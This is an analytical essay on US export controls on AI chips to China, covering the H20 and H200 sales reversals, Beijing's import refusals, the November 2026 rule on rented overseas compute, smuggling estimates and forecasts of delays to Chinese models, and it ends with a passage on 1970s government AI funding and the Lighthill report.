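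Older types of chips are a closer comparison. They were also subsidized, but China could still buy most of the tools to make them. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes Chinese firms as increasingly competitive in these chips and still dependent on foreign suppliers for advanced lithography. This is what one would expect if the controls worked. But advanced chips are also harder to make, and CSIS finds that the controls led Chinese firms to shift their efforts towards older chips. For both reasons, the difference between the two types is larger than the effect of the controls on advanced chips.

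Most tools for bonding one die on top of another remain outside the controls, so they offer a third comparison. Epoch AI reports that China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one such tool, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Huawei plans to stack logic dies to make up for its less densely packed transistors, though it does not plan to do so in Ascend chips until 2030. The controls appear to have changed which technology Huawei pursues, although one company's sales are a noisy measure.

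HBM probably shows the effect of a control most clearly, because the rule has a precise date and cut off one part of a chip while the other parts remained available. Patel and colleagues estimate that, with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. The 5 million figure is surely too high. It assumes that SMIC would give Ascend chips all of its most advanced capacity and that Huawei could buy about 40 million stacks during a worldwide shortage, when even Nvidia was planning to use less memory. Still, they note that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to loosen HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines. The request suggests that China could not easily replace foreign HBM.

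### How long the controls take to reach AI models

Controls on finished chips work fastest. Buying and installing chips takes roughly 6 to 12 months, and developing a model on them takes another 6 to 18. A ban should therefore start to affect new models after about two years, or sooner if it limits how many users a developer can serve.

Controls on chipmaking tools take perhaps five years to affect AI models. A chipmaker has to install the machines, tune its process and increase production before it ships more chips, and only then can developers train models on them. SMIC lost access to EUV equipment in 2019, and by about 2023 the loss was visibly limiting its chips. Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) take less time than controls on tools but more than controls on finished chips, although China's HBM stockpile has added to the delay. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026,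 which would put the first clear effects on models in 2027 or 2028.

These lags apply only if Chinese developers use Chinese chips. As long as developers could buy, rent or smuggle Nvidia chips, SMIC's difficulties had little effect on their models. The tool controls therefore slow Chinese AI only to the extent that the chip controls also work, and anyone judging the tool controls by Chinese models released before 2026 would probably miss most of their effect.

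By these estimates, the effects of the October 2022 tool controls, the HBM rule and the November 2026 rule on rented computing power should all reach Chinese models between late 2027 and 2029. If the gap with American models then widens, it will be hard to tell which of the three caused it.

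## Nvidia's H20 and H200: sales banned, allowed and refused

Most American controls on AI chips have only become stricter, so there is no later period of easier access to compare with. Nvidia's H20 and H200 are exceptions. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the US government stopped sales of the H20 to China, allowed them again, and then moved to allow sales of the H200, a much faster chip. If access to American chips determines how fast Chinese AI advances, Chinese models should improve more slowly after a ban and faster after it ends.

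### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 rule. It is slow at training, but IFP estimates it is 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running finished models. By April 2025 China had about a million H20s, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered 1.3 million more for over $16 billion. That month the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell H20s to China, because buyers might use the chips in supercomputers.

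The government reversed its decision that summer in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds, although, according to Fortune (2025), it had still not written this arrangement into any regulation by August. Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues eased. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November earnings call puts actual sales at about $50 million, roughly a three-hundredth of the value of the April order. On that call (*Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025), finance chief Colette Kress blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

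### The H200 and its conditions

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the revenue, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20.

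The rule followed in January, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An exporter had to meet several conditions:

- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test a sample from every shipment. The government collected its 25 per cent as a tariff when the chips arrived for testing.
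- Exports of a chip to China could not exceed half of what American customers had received since its launch. The rule's introduction counts units and its binding text counts processing power, which comes to the same thing for a single model.
- Exports could not delay any American order for advanced chips, or use foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- The buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

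The Bureau kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres abroad.

### The Chinese government's refusal

Before the rule took effect, Beijing had signalled that it would approve purchases only in "special circumstances", according to investingLive's *US eases Nvidia H200 export rules to China under strict conditions* (2026). In February, Tang and Tran described reports that officials were tying some approvals to minimum purchases of Chinese chips and had cautioned firms against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary.

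By May about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy H200s, but none had received any (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, 2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

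Beijing relaxed its position slightly that month. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import* cites a report that officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prioritize Chinese processors for running models. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

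On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Two days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed how many chips companies had applied to sell. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) gives the exact number approved. The first two rows of the table include the MI325X, a comparable chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD.

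| Stage | Chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US licence applications, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| US approvals in the same period | 879,868 | Mathur |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | CNA, two anonymous sources |
| H200s Beijing was willing to approve, July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 | CNA, citing The Information |
| H200s delivered to several large internet companies | About 10,000 each | CNA, one anonymous source |

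The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kessler's testimony implies that nearly all of the 600,000 chips arrived after mid-July, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. Judging by CNA's prices, an H200 in an eight-chip server cost about $37,500 in China in late 2025. $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips at that price, or 128,000 at half that price. Nvidia may not yet have counted many of the stored chips as sold, or the anonymous sources may have been wrong.

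Deliveries were few despite strong demand. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that they could legally import. In early December, Mint still described H200 imports as blocked "in effect".

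### Why the reversals showed so little

Imposing and lifting a policy repeatedly can give better evidence of its effect than introducing it once. Many things might slow Chinese developers in a given year, but few would slow them after each ban and speed them up after each reversal. This evidence is only useful if the supply of chips changes when the rule does, and the change lasts long enough to affect models.

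The H20 ban lasted only a few months, while buying chips, installing them and developing a model takes one to two and a half years. China also already had about a million H20s. The large order in early 2025 may have been an attempt to stock up, since reports of a coming rule were already circulating. The H20 is mainly useful for running models, so a shortage would have affected how many users a developer could serve more than when it released its next model.

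When the United States allowed sales again, few chips followed. The number of chips China legally imports is roughly the smallest of three quantities:

imports = min(A, B, D),

where A is the number the United States permits, B the number Beijing permits, and D the number Chinese companies want to buy. In the first half of 2025, A was the smallest. By mid-2026 A was about 880,000 and B below 200,000, so abolishing the American limit would have added nothing.

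American controls may still have reduced Chinese imports, because Beijing may have restricted purchases partly out of fear that the United States would cut off supplies again. Without a history of controls, it might have let companies buy freely. Lifting a control in 2026 can therefore have almost no effect on imports, even if never having imposed it would have made a large difference.

Legal deliveries of Nvidia's data-centre chips never recovered from the April 2025 ban, so Chinese developers experienced one long interruption. That interruption is weak evidence of how much they depend on American chips, because they had other sources. Mint cites an IFP estimate that chips rented abroad and smuggled chips provide over two fifths of China's AI compute. The H200 decision also cannot explain recent Chinese successes, since Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, a month before the first reported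 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent.

### A forecast that failed

In early 2026 the publication The Substrate estimated that legal imports, mainly H200s, would supply about 60 per cent of China's new training compute that year. It assumed a cap of 890,000 H200s and said China was unlikely to block the imports.

The assumption about American policy was remarkably good, since the US government had approved 879,868 chips by May. The forecast failed because Beijing did not let most of them in. Suppose The Substrate's forecast amounts to 100 units of new compute, with 60 units from 890,000 imported H200s and 40 from other sources. If only 100,000 H200s arrived, which is probably generous, they would provide

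60 × 100,000 / 890,000 = 6.7 units.

Total new compute would then be 46.7 units, and the imported share would be 14 per cent instead of 60. This calculation assumes that all the legal imports in the forecast are H200s and that Chinese companies did not make up for the missing chips by renting or smuggling more.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much Beijing's refusal delayed Chinese developers. If China's compute would have tripled over the year with the H200s, losing 53 per cent of the additions would delay reaching that level by about six months. If methods improve at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, China would reach the expected capability only about two months late. Even losing most of the forecast imports would therefore be hard to detect in capability scores.

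There were warnings at the time. Nvidia had sold almost no H20s after the first reversal. On the day the Bureau posted the H200 rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that White House adviser David Sacks had said China was "rejecting" the chip. Tang and Tran wrote in February that Beijing was unlikely to allow unrestricted imports and would probably use H200s temporarily while Chinese production grew. Their prediction was closer to what happened, though they gave no number and also expected the policy to help Chinese developers in the short term.

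A forecast like this should give separate results for a block and for open imports. Suppose a forecaster considers a block 20 per cent likely, and expects imports to supply 14 per cent of new compute with a block and 60 per cent without one. The probability-weighted average is about 51 per cent, which is not what the forecaster expects in either case.

Estimates of what China would have done without export controls have the same weakness. The Foundation for American Innovation's prediction that tens of millions of leading chips would flow into China assumes that Beijing would let them in. That was reasonable for 2022 and 2023, when Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s, but it looks wrong for 2026, at least for the H200. Beijing might treat Nvidia's newest chips differently, because Chinese manufacturers are much further from matching them.

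### Where the denied chips go

In April 2025 IFP argued that stopping H20 sales to China would help American developers. Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so manufacturing capacity reserved for Chinese orders could instead produce better chips for the United States and its allies. If that is right, an export control widens the gap between the two countries by slowing Chinese developers and speeding up American ones, and the world's most capable models arrive sooner.

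The H200 rule was written with this possibility in mind, but an exporter cannot meet its conditions if chip production is the bottleneck, because each exported H200 uses capacity that an American customer is waiting for. If there is spare capacity, the exporter can meet the conditions, but refusing the export would not get American developers more chips. The Bureau approved nearly 880,000 chips while Nvidia's customers were queuing for its products. It may have believed that H200 production did not take capacity from newer chips, or it may have been lenient. The rule also allows for "normal lead times", so a long wait need not count as a delay.

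The evidence that supply was limited is fairly strong. According to VectorShift, Nvidia said in November 2025 that cloud companies were sold out and that its installed chips were fully in use. A year later Kress said that the backlog for chips such as Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, meant that the latest restrictions would not reduce revenue. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) contrasts this with the bank Jefferies' forecast that the restrictions could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Kress had an interest in reassuring investors, but her explanation makes sense only if other customers would take the chips.

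Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to July 2025 are weaker evidence. Data-centre revenue grew even though H20 revenue fell by $4 billion, according to the earnings call transcript published by AlphaStreet, but demand was rising so quickly that revenue might have grown anyway. Records of how TSMC divided production between Nvidia's chips before and after the ban would show whether H20 capacity went to American orders.

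Even when supply is limited, American developers may still be unable to use the chips China is denied. Nvidia listed electric power among the constraints, and a data centre without enough power cannot run extra chips. A finished H200 is also worth little to a leading American laboratory. Tang and Tran note that American data centres were already retiring theirs. American developers benefit mainly when an order is stopped early enough for the factory to make something else.

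Even complete reallocation would probably speed up American developers only slightly. In processing power, the 890,000 H200s in The Substrate's forecast would add only about 4 per cent to the US production that IFP expects in 2026. If American compute triples each year, a 4 per cent increase is worth about two weeks, or somewhat more if the factory uses the capacity for newer chips. The same H200s matter far more to China because it has so few chips. Their total processing power roughly equals Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire output in 2026.

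TSMC had already made the H200s now in Hong Kong, so Beijing's refusal did not free manufacturing capacity for American customers. As long as the chips stay in storage, developers in neither country can use them. Mint suggests that Beijing could let them into the mainland gradually to ease the shortage. If there really are 600,000, they would give Chinese developers about two thirds as much computing power as Huawei's estimated output for the year.

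## The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

Chinese developers can use chips without importing them legally. While Nvidia's H200s sat in Hong Kong, Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres and buying smuggled ones at home. In November 2026 the US government moved to restrict the renting. ChinaTalk soon published an estimate of how many months this would delay AI development in China, and events in 2027 will partly test that estimate.

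### Renting chips abroad

The October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The rule did not specify whether this included a foreign data centre that kept the chips and rented out their computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

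MSPoweruser's *Chinese AI Firms Fly Hard Drives, Tap Foreign Nvidia Servers* relays a Wall Street Journal report that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their company rented about 300 Nvidia servers there, trained a model and took its parameters home. At eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

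Larger companies made longer commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of the computing power for five to seven years. ChinaTalk finds that three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

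Chinese developers now appear able to train large models on these chips, although ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* doubted this in April 2026 because of the delay in sending data between countries. Training needs very fast links between chips in the same data centre, but the training data can be sent in advance or, if necessary, carried there in a suitcase. Moonshot rents the chips it trains its models on and prefers foreign providers, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

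### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates and puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One estimate starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s, about half of them in a single case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI reduced this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raised it to about 530,000 to account for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one probably handles, which gives about 700,000.

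The weakest assumption is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. The same 300,000 chips would imply eight times as much smuggling at 10 per cent as at 80 per cent. A single new case can also change the estimates a lot. News of the Supermicro charges raised ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

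Trade statistics offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A sixfold gap is hard to attribute to the innocent discrepancies that are common in customs figures. The American nonprofit C4ADS traced individual shipments and found much less, only $13.4 million of Nvidia chips passing through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

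### How much of China's compute is rented

| Estimate | Rented | Smuggled | Total, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million (37%) | 452,000 (16%) | 2.8 million |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Not counted | 660,000 (about a third) | About 2 million, without rentals |
| IFP, autumn 2026 | 1 million (nearly a quarter) | About a fifth | 4.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million (a fifth) | Not given | About 6 million, implied by the share |

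The IFP shares cited here are from the Hindustan Times, and the totals are from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the same research.

ChinaTalk lowered its estimate of the rented share of China's computing power from over a third to about a fifth within seven months. The share fell because the total implied by ChinaTalk's estimates roughly doubled, while its estimate of rented compute rose only slightly. Some of the increase in the total is real growth, and some comes from a new estimation model.

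The April figure for rentals was probably too high. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100 equivalents added at sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam between January and October 2026. Adding these to April's 1.03 million gives over 1.7 million, well above November's figure of 1.2 million. The April figure may have included some capacity still under construction, but its range of 600,000 to 1.8 million also allowed for a large error.

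ChinaTalk had a second analyst check the April total by estimating how much compute China's AI industry would need, instead of counting chips. He also arrived at 2.8 million. ChinaTalk describes this method as less precise and more dependent on guesswork, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems.

Rented chips are more useful for training leading models than their share suggests, because they tend to be newer and in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the Chinese compute suitable for such training.

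### What the rule requires

BIS (2026) announced the rule in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November. (The announcement calls AI "super intelligence", as US government documents now do.) BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million points of processing performance, the same score used in the earlier chip controls. An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which most reports round to 750. With that many chips, DeepSeek would have needed nearly five months to pre-train V3, instead of 54 days. A developer could still train a model like V3 without triggering the rule, but V3 is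 two years old and newer flagships are much larger.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count as one if they are networked to share their resources and workloads, so operators cannot simply divide a large cluster among several buildings. The rule also covers chips after delivery. According to The National Law Review (2026), an operator with chips already installed needs permission before it starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies. Four other provisions matter for the size of the effect:

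- BIS reviews each application for a data-centre licence case by case, and the rule does not list the factors it will consider for these licences.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever will use them. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly.
- Data centres do not need a licence for computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which choose what products or videos to show a user. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes that anyone using this exemption must report it to BIS.
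- Existing providers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to BIS guidance that Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, describes.

An existing provider that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a company that plans to buy more Nvidia chips, but much less so for one that already has all it needs. BIS also claims that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which would let it punish past conduct. That claim is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had them.

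The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company could legally rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects the government to address this.

### ChinaTalk's delay model

ChinaTalk's main estimate is that the rule adds about six months to the US lead, measured as compute delay. Its model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

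The most important input is the rule's reach, the percentage of China's rented compute that the rule stops. Reach depends on how much of this compute the rule covers, how many licences BIS grants, and how much capacity still gets to Chinese companies through intermediaries. ChinaTalk finds that each additional 10 percentage points of reach adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. A six-month delay therefore corresponds to stopping somewhat more than half of rented compute, and stopping all of it would cause a delay of more than ten months.

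A simple way to combine the three factors is to multiply them. Suppose the rule covers 95 per cent of rented compute, BIS refuses licences for 80 per cent of that, and a quarter of the refused capacity leaks through. The reach is

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.57,

or a delay of a little over six months. If BIS refuses only half and half of that leaks, the reach falls to 24 per cent and the delay to about two and a half months. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why ChinaTalk attributes about half of the spread in its results to uncertainty about reach.

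IFP's forecast from before the rule allows a rough check. It expected China's rented compute to grow from 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027, and its total compute from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. If all rentals ended and nothing replaced them, China would have 6 million at the end of 2027. With total compute growing 1.91-fold a year, the delay would be

ln(8.8/6.0) / ln(1.91) = 0.59 years,

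or about seven months. This is compatible with ChinaTalk's ten months or more, which applies a year later and only to large clusters, where renting is more common.

The result depends heavily on how fast renting would have grown without the rule, and forecasters disagree about this. ChinaTalk cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that overseas leasing by China's largest cloud companies would double by 2029. At that rate, rented compute would reach about 1.26 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2027. The table applies the same calculation to both forecasts, leaving the rest of China's compute unchanged.

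| Rented compute at the end of 2027 without the rule | Delay if all renting stops | Delay if only new renting stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million (IFP) | 7.1 months | 4.2 months |
| 1.26 million (SemiAnalysis growth rate) | 5.0 months | 1.0 month |

The second row is probably too low, because SemiAnalysis measured electric power and newer chips do more work per watt. Still, a rule that exempts existing contracts could have almost no effect if renting was about to level off.

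None of these figures measures a delay in capability. If methods improve 6-fold a year (Ho and colleagues' central estimate), a six-month delay in compute becomes a delay of about 1.6 months in capability at IFP's growth rate. Epoch AI's interval for progress in methods gives a range of roughly one to three months. The title's "six months" could therefore mislead readers who compare it directly with the seven-month gap between Chinese and American models.

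### What could weaken the rule

The exemption for recommender systems may be the largest gap. The data-centre company DayOne runs the two biggest Johor sites and gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, according to ChinaTalk. ByteDance owns TikTok, whose central product is a recommender system. The same chips can rank videos or train a language model, so BIS would have to find out how they were being used.

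BIS's record on licences is mixed. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have roughly doubled the pool of rented computing power. But ChinaTalk questions whether the Commerce Department will enforce a rule that other parts of the government wrote, especially after President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive.

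Companies will also look for other ways to get computing power. Moonshot has tried to rent more chips in Europe, according to Reuters' sources, and an analyst cited by the Hindustan Times thinks middlemen could lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The rule applies there too, but fewer officials may be watching. Critics cited by Gear Live argue that such controls only move demand for compute elsewhere. Smuggling may also increase. After the United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of AI chips were smuggled into China by July.

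These workarounds reduce the rule's effect but are unlikely to eliminate it. A company that has to replace a cluster of 50,000 chips in Johor with several small clusters, or with smuggled servers that Nvidia won't repair, loses time and money even if it ends up with as many chips.

### The first reports of delays

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but Reuters reported on 26 November that it had not done so. One source said Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, and that the new rule could delay this to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

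Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. On this schedule, its next major model would come out in January 2027. A source told Reuters that the company expects the interval to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The source estimated that Kimi K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

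Larger companies have made similar statements in public. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of compute could get worse over the next two years. The Hindustan Times reports that both companies are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, which smaller developers lack.

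The rule cannot explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November release date. It took effect only on 19 November, and existing providers had three more months to get a licence. A model due that month should have been almost finished by then. At most, the rule could account for a further delay from December into 2027.

Some providers pulled back before the rule. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November after US officials raised concerns. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told data-centre operators the same month to get at least 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese companies. Similar pressure could have affected Z.ai, but Reuters' sources do not mention it.

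Release dates are also an incomplete measure, because a developer with too little compute can release a weaker model on time. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 that month, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, the delay to GLM-5.5 may have had little effect on the capability of Z.ai's models.

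### Distillation as a rival cause

American companies were making distillation harder well before the rule. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. One of Reuters' sources said increasingly effective safeguards had partly caused the delay to GLM-5.5. Another said such safeguards had slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

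Losing access to American models could matter more than losing rented chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. Following therefore saves them about seven months, several times the capability delay that the rental rule seems likely to cause. But distillation is only part of how they follow. Chinese developers also adopt methods that American companies have already proven, read blog posts by those companies' researchers, and buy similar training data, and blocking suspicious accounts doesn't prevent any of these.

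IFP's figures give this estimate some support. ServerNews reports that IFP puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16 to 1 and the capability gap at 6.5 months. If compute grows 3-fold and methods improve 6-fold a year, a 16-fold difference in compute would by itself produce a gap of ln(16)/ln(18) years, or 11.5 months. Following American models could explain the five-month difference, but the assumed rates are too uncertain to rule out other explanations.

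Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, suggested a way to tell the two causes apart. He told Lin that blocking distillation should first affect post-training, and therefore the smaller updates between major models, while restricting compute should mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagships. GLM-5.5 fits this otherwise sensible distinction poorly, because it is a flagship and distillation safeguards reportedly helped delay it.

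### Reasons to blame the rule

Chinese developers have good reason to exaggerate the rule's effect. Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and need new models to attract investors. Blaming a foreign government's rule for a late model is more comfortable than admitting to a failed training run or a dependence on copying Claude. Tencent can use the rule to excuse slow progress, and Alibaba can use it to promote its own chips.

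The companies also have reasons to play down a shortage of computing power. Investors may not want to fund a start-up that says it cannot get enough. Reuters' sources spoke anonymously and their employers did not comment, so it is unclear whether the sources were repeating an official excuse or revealing something the companies wanted to hide.

The statements about distillation are more credible, at least for Moonshot. The company has publicly rejected suggestions that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, so an insider who says that safeguards against distillation slowed it is contradicting its public position. The estimate of twelve months or more is weaker evidence because it is a forecast of what would happen if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, which even strict enforcement might not achieve.

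### What to look for in 2027

In June 2026, before the rule, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, and the head of Z.ai replied that it would happen sooner. A lag of six to seven months also implies a match around January. If no Chinese model has reached that level by the end of March, Chinese progress will have slowed. The rule probably would not be the main cause, because existing providers could continue until mid-February and developers need months to train and release a model.

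| Date | Evidence for an effect of the rule | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2027 | BIS refuses most licences, and operators in Johor stop serving Chinese developers | BIS grants most licences, or operators continue without them and go unpunished |
| End of March 2027 | GLM-5.5 is still unreleased, and Z.ai has lost rented clusters it was training on | Z.ai releases GLM-5.5 with the planned size and capability |
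| July 2027 | Kimi K4 is late or clearly weaker than expected, and Moonshot has lost most of its overseas compute | Kimi K4 comes out early in the year with the usual improvement |
| End of 2027 | China rents about 1 million H100 equivalents or fewer | China rents close to the 2.8 million that IFP forecast |

A release of Kimi K4 in January would be only weak evidence that the rule is ineffective, because Moonshot could have trained it before the deadline. The model after K4 would be a better test. The figures for the end of 2027 will also need careful interpretation, since estimates of rented compute for the same year can differ by hundreds of thousands of chips.

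The most informative comparison is between developers. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin, says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai of distillation, so safeguards against it should affect all three. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall further behind after February 2027 and Z.ai does not, the rental rule is the more likely cause. If all three fall behind by similar amounts, the safeguards are the more likely cause. Three companies are too few for a reliable estimate, and trouble with Huawei's chips could delay Z.ai enough to hide the difference.

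## Government AI programmes from the 1970s to the 1990s

AI researchers who lost government money in the 1970s had fewer alternatives than a Chinese developer that loses its rented chips in Malaysia but can look for others in Europe. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that the researchers' computers were expensive, a few laboratories did most of the leading work, and AI had produced little that companies wanted to buy. In the 1960s the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in the 1970s) reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. If public money has ever determined the pace of AI development, the effect should be easiest to find in the decades when governments cut that money and then restored it.

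### The Lighthill report and British AI

By the early 1970s the Science Research Council, the main public funder of British university science, was concerned that AI researchers had not delivered the results they had promised. It asked James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, to review the field. According to *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), he spent 39 working days on the review. The Council published his report in 1973.

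Lighthill supported research on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain. He opposed the work meant to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important British centre for AI, specialised in that work. Lighthill also thought parts of the field had hit a mathematical obstacle. In theorem proving, the number of possibilities to check grew so quickly with the size of the problem that faster computers hardly helped.

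The Lighthill report is usually blamed for ending British support for AI. It is hard to say how much the cuts delayed research, because the Edinburgh laboratory was in trouble before them. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes conflicts so serious that the university considered moving one research group out of the department. If a funder cuts a laboratory because it is already failing, the cut will look more damaging than it was. The Council may also have made up its mind before the report was written. According to Communications of the ACM, it commissioned the report to justify withdrawing Michie's funding. Agar makes the more cautious claim that it gave Lighthill a preliminary steer.

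Accounts of what happened next differ. In 1982 Lighthill wrote that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines", though he had an obvious interest in saying so. An official review that October recommended a significant upgrading of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the laboratory, which had stayed open, had fallen behind but was still worth building on. Geoffrey Hinton, later a pioneer of deep learning, received his PhD in AI there in 1978. According to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he went on to Sussex, San Diego and Carnegie Mellon University before settling in Toronto. One career cannot show that the cuts drove people abroad, but when a researcher does leave, the country loses much more than the field does.

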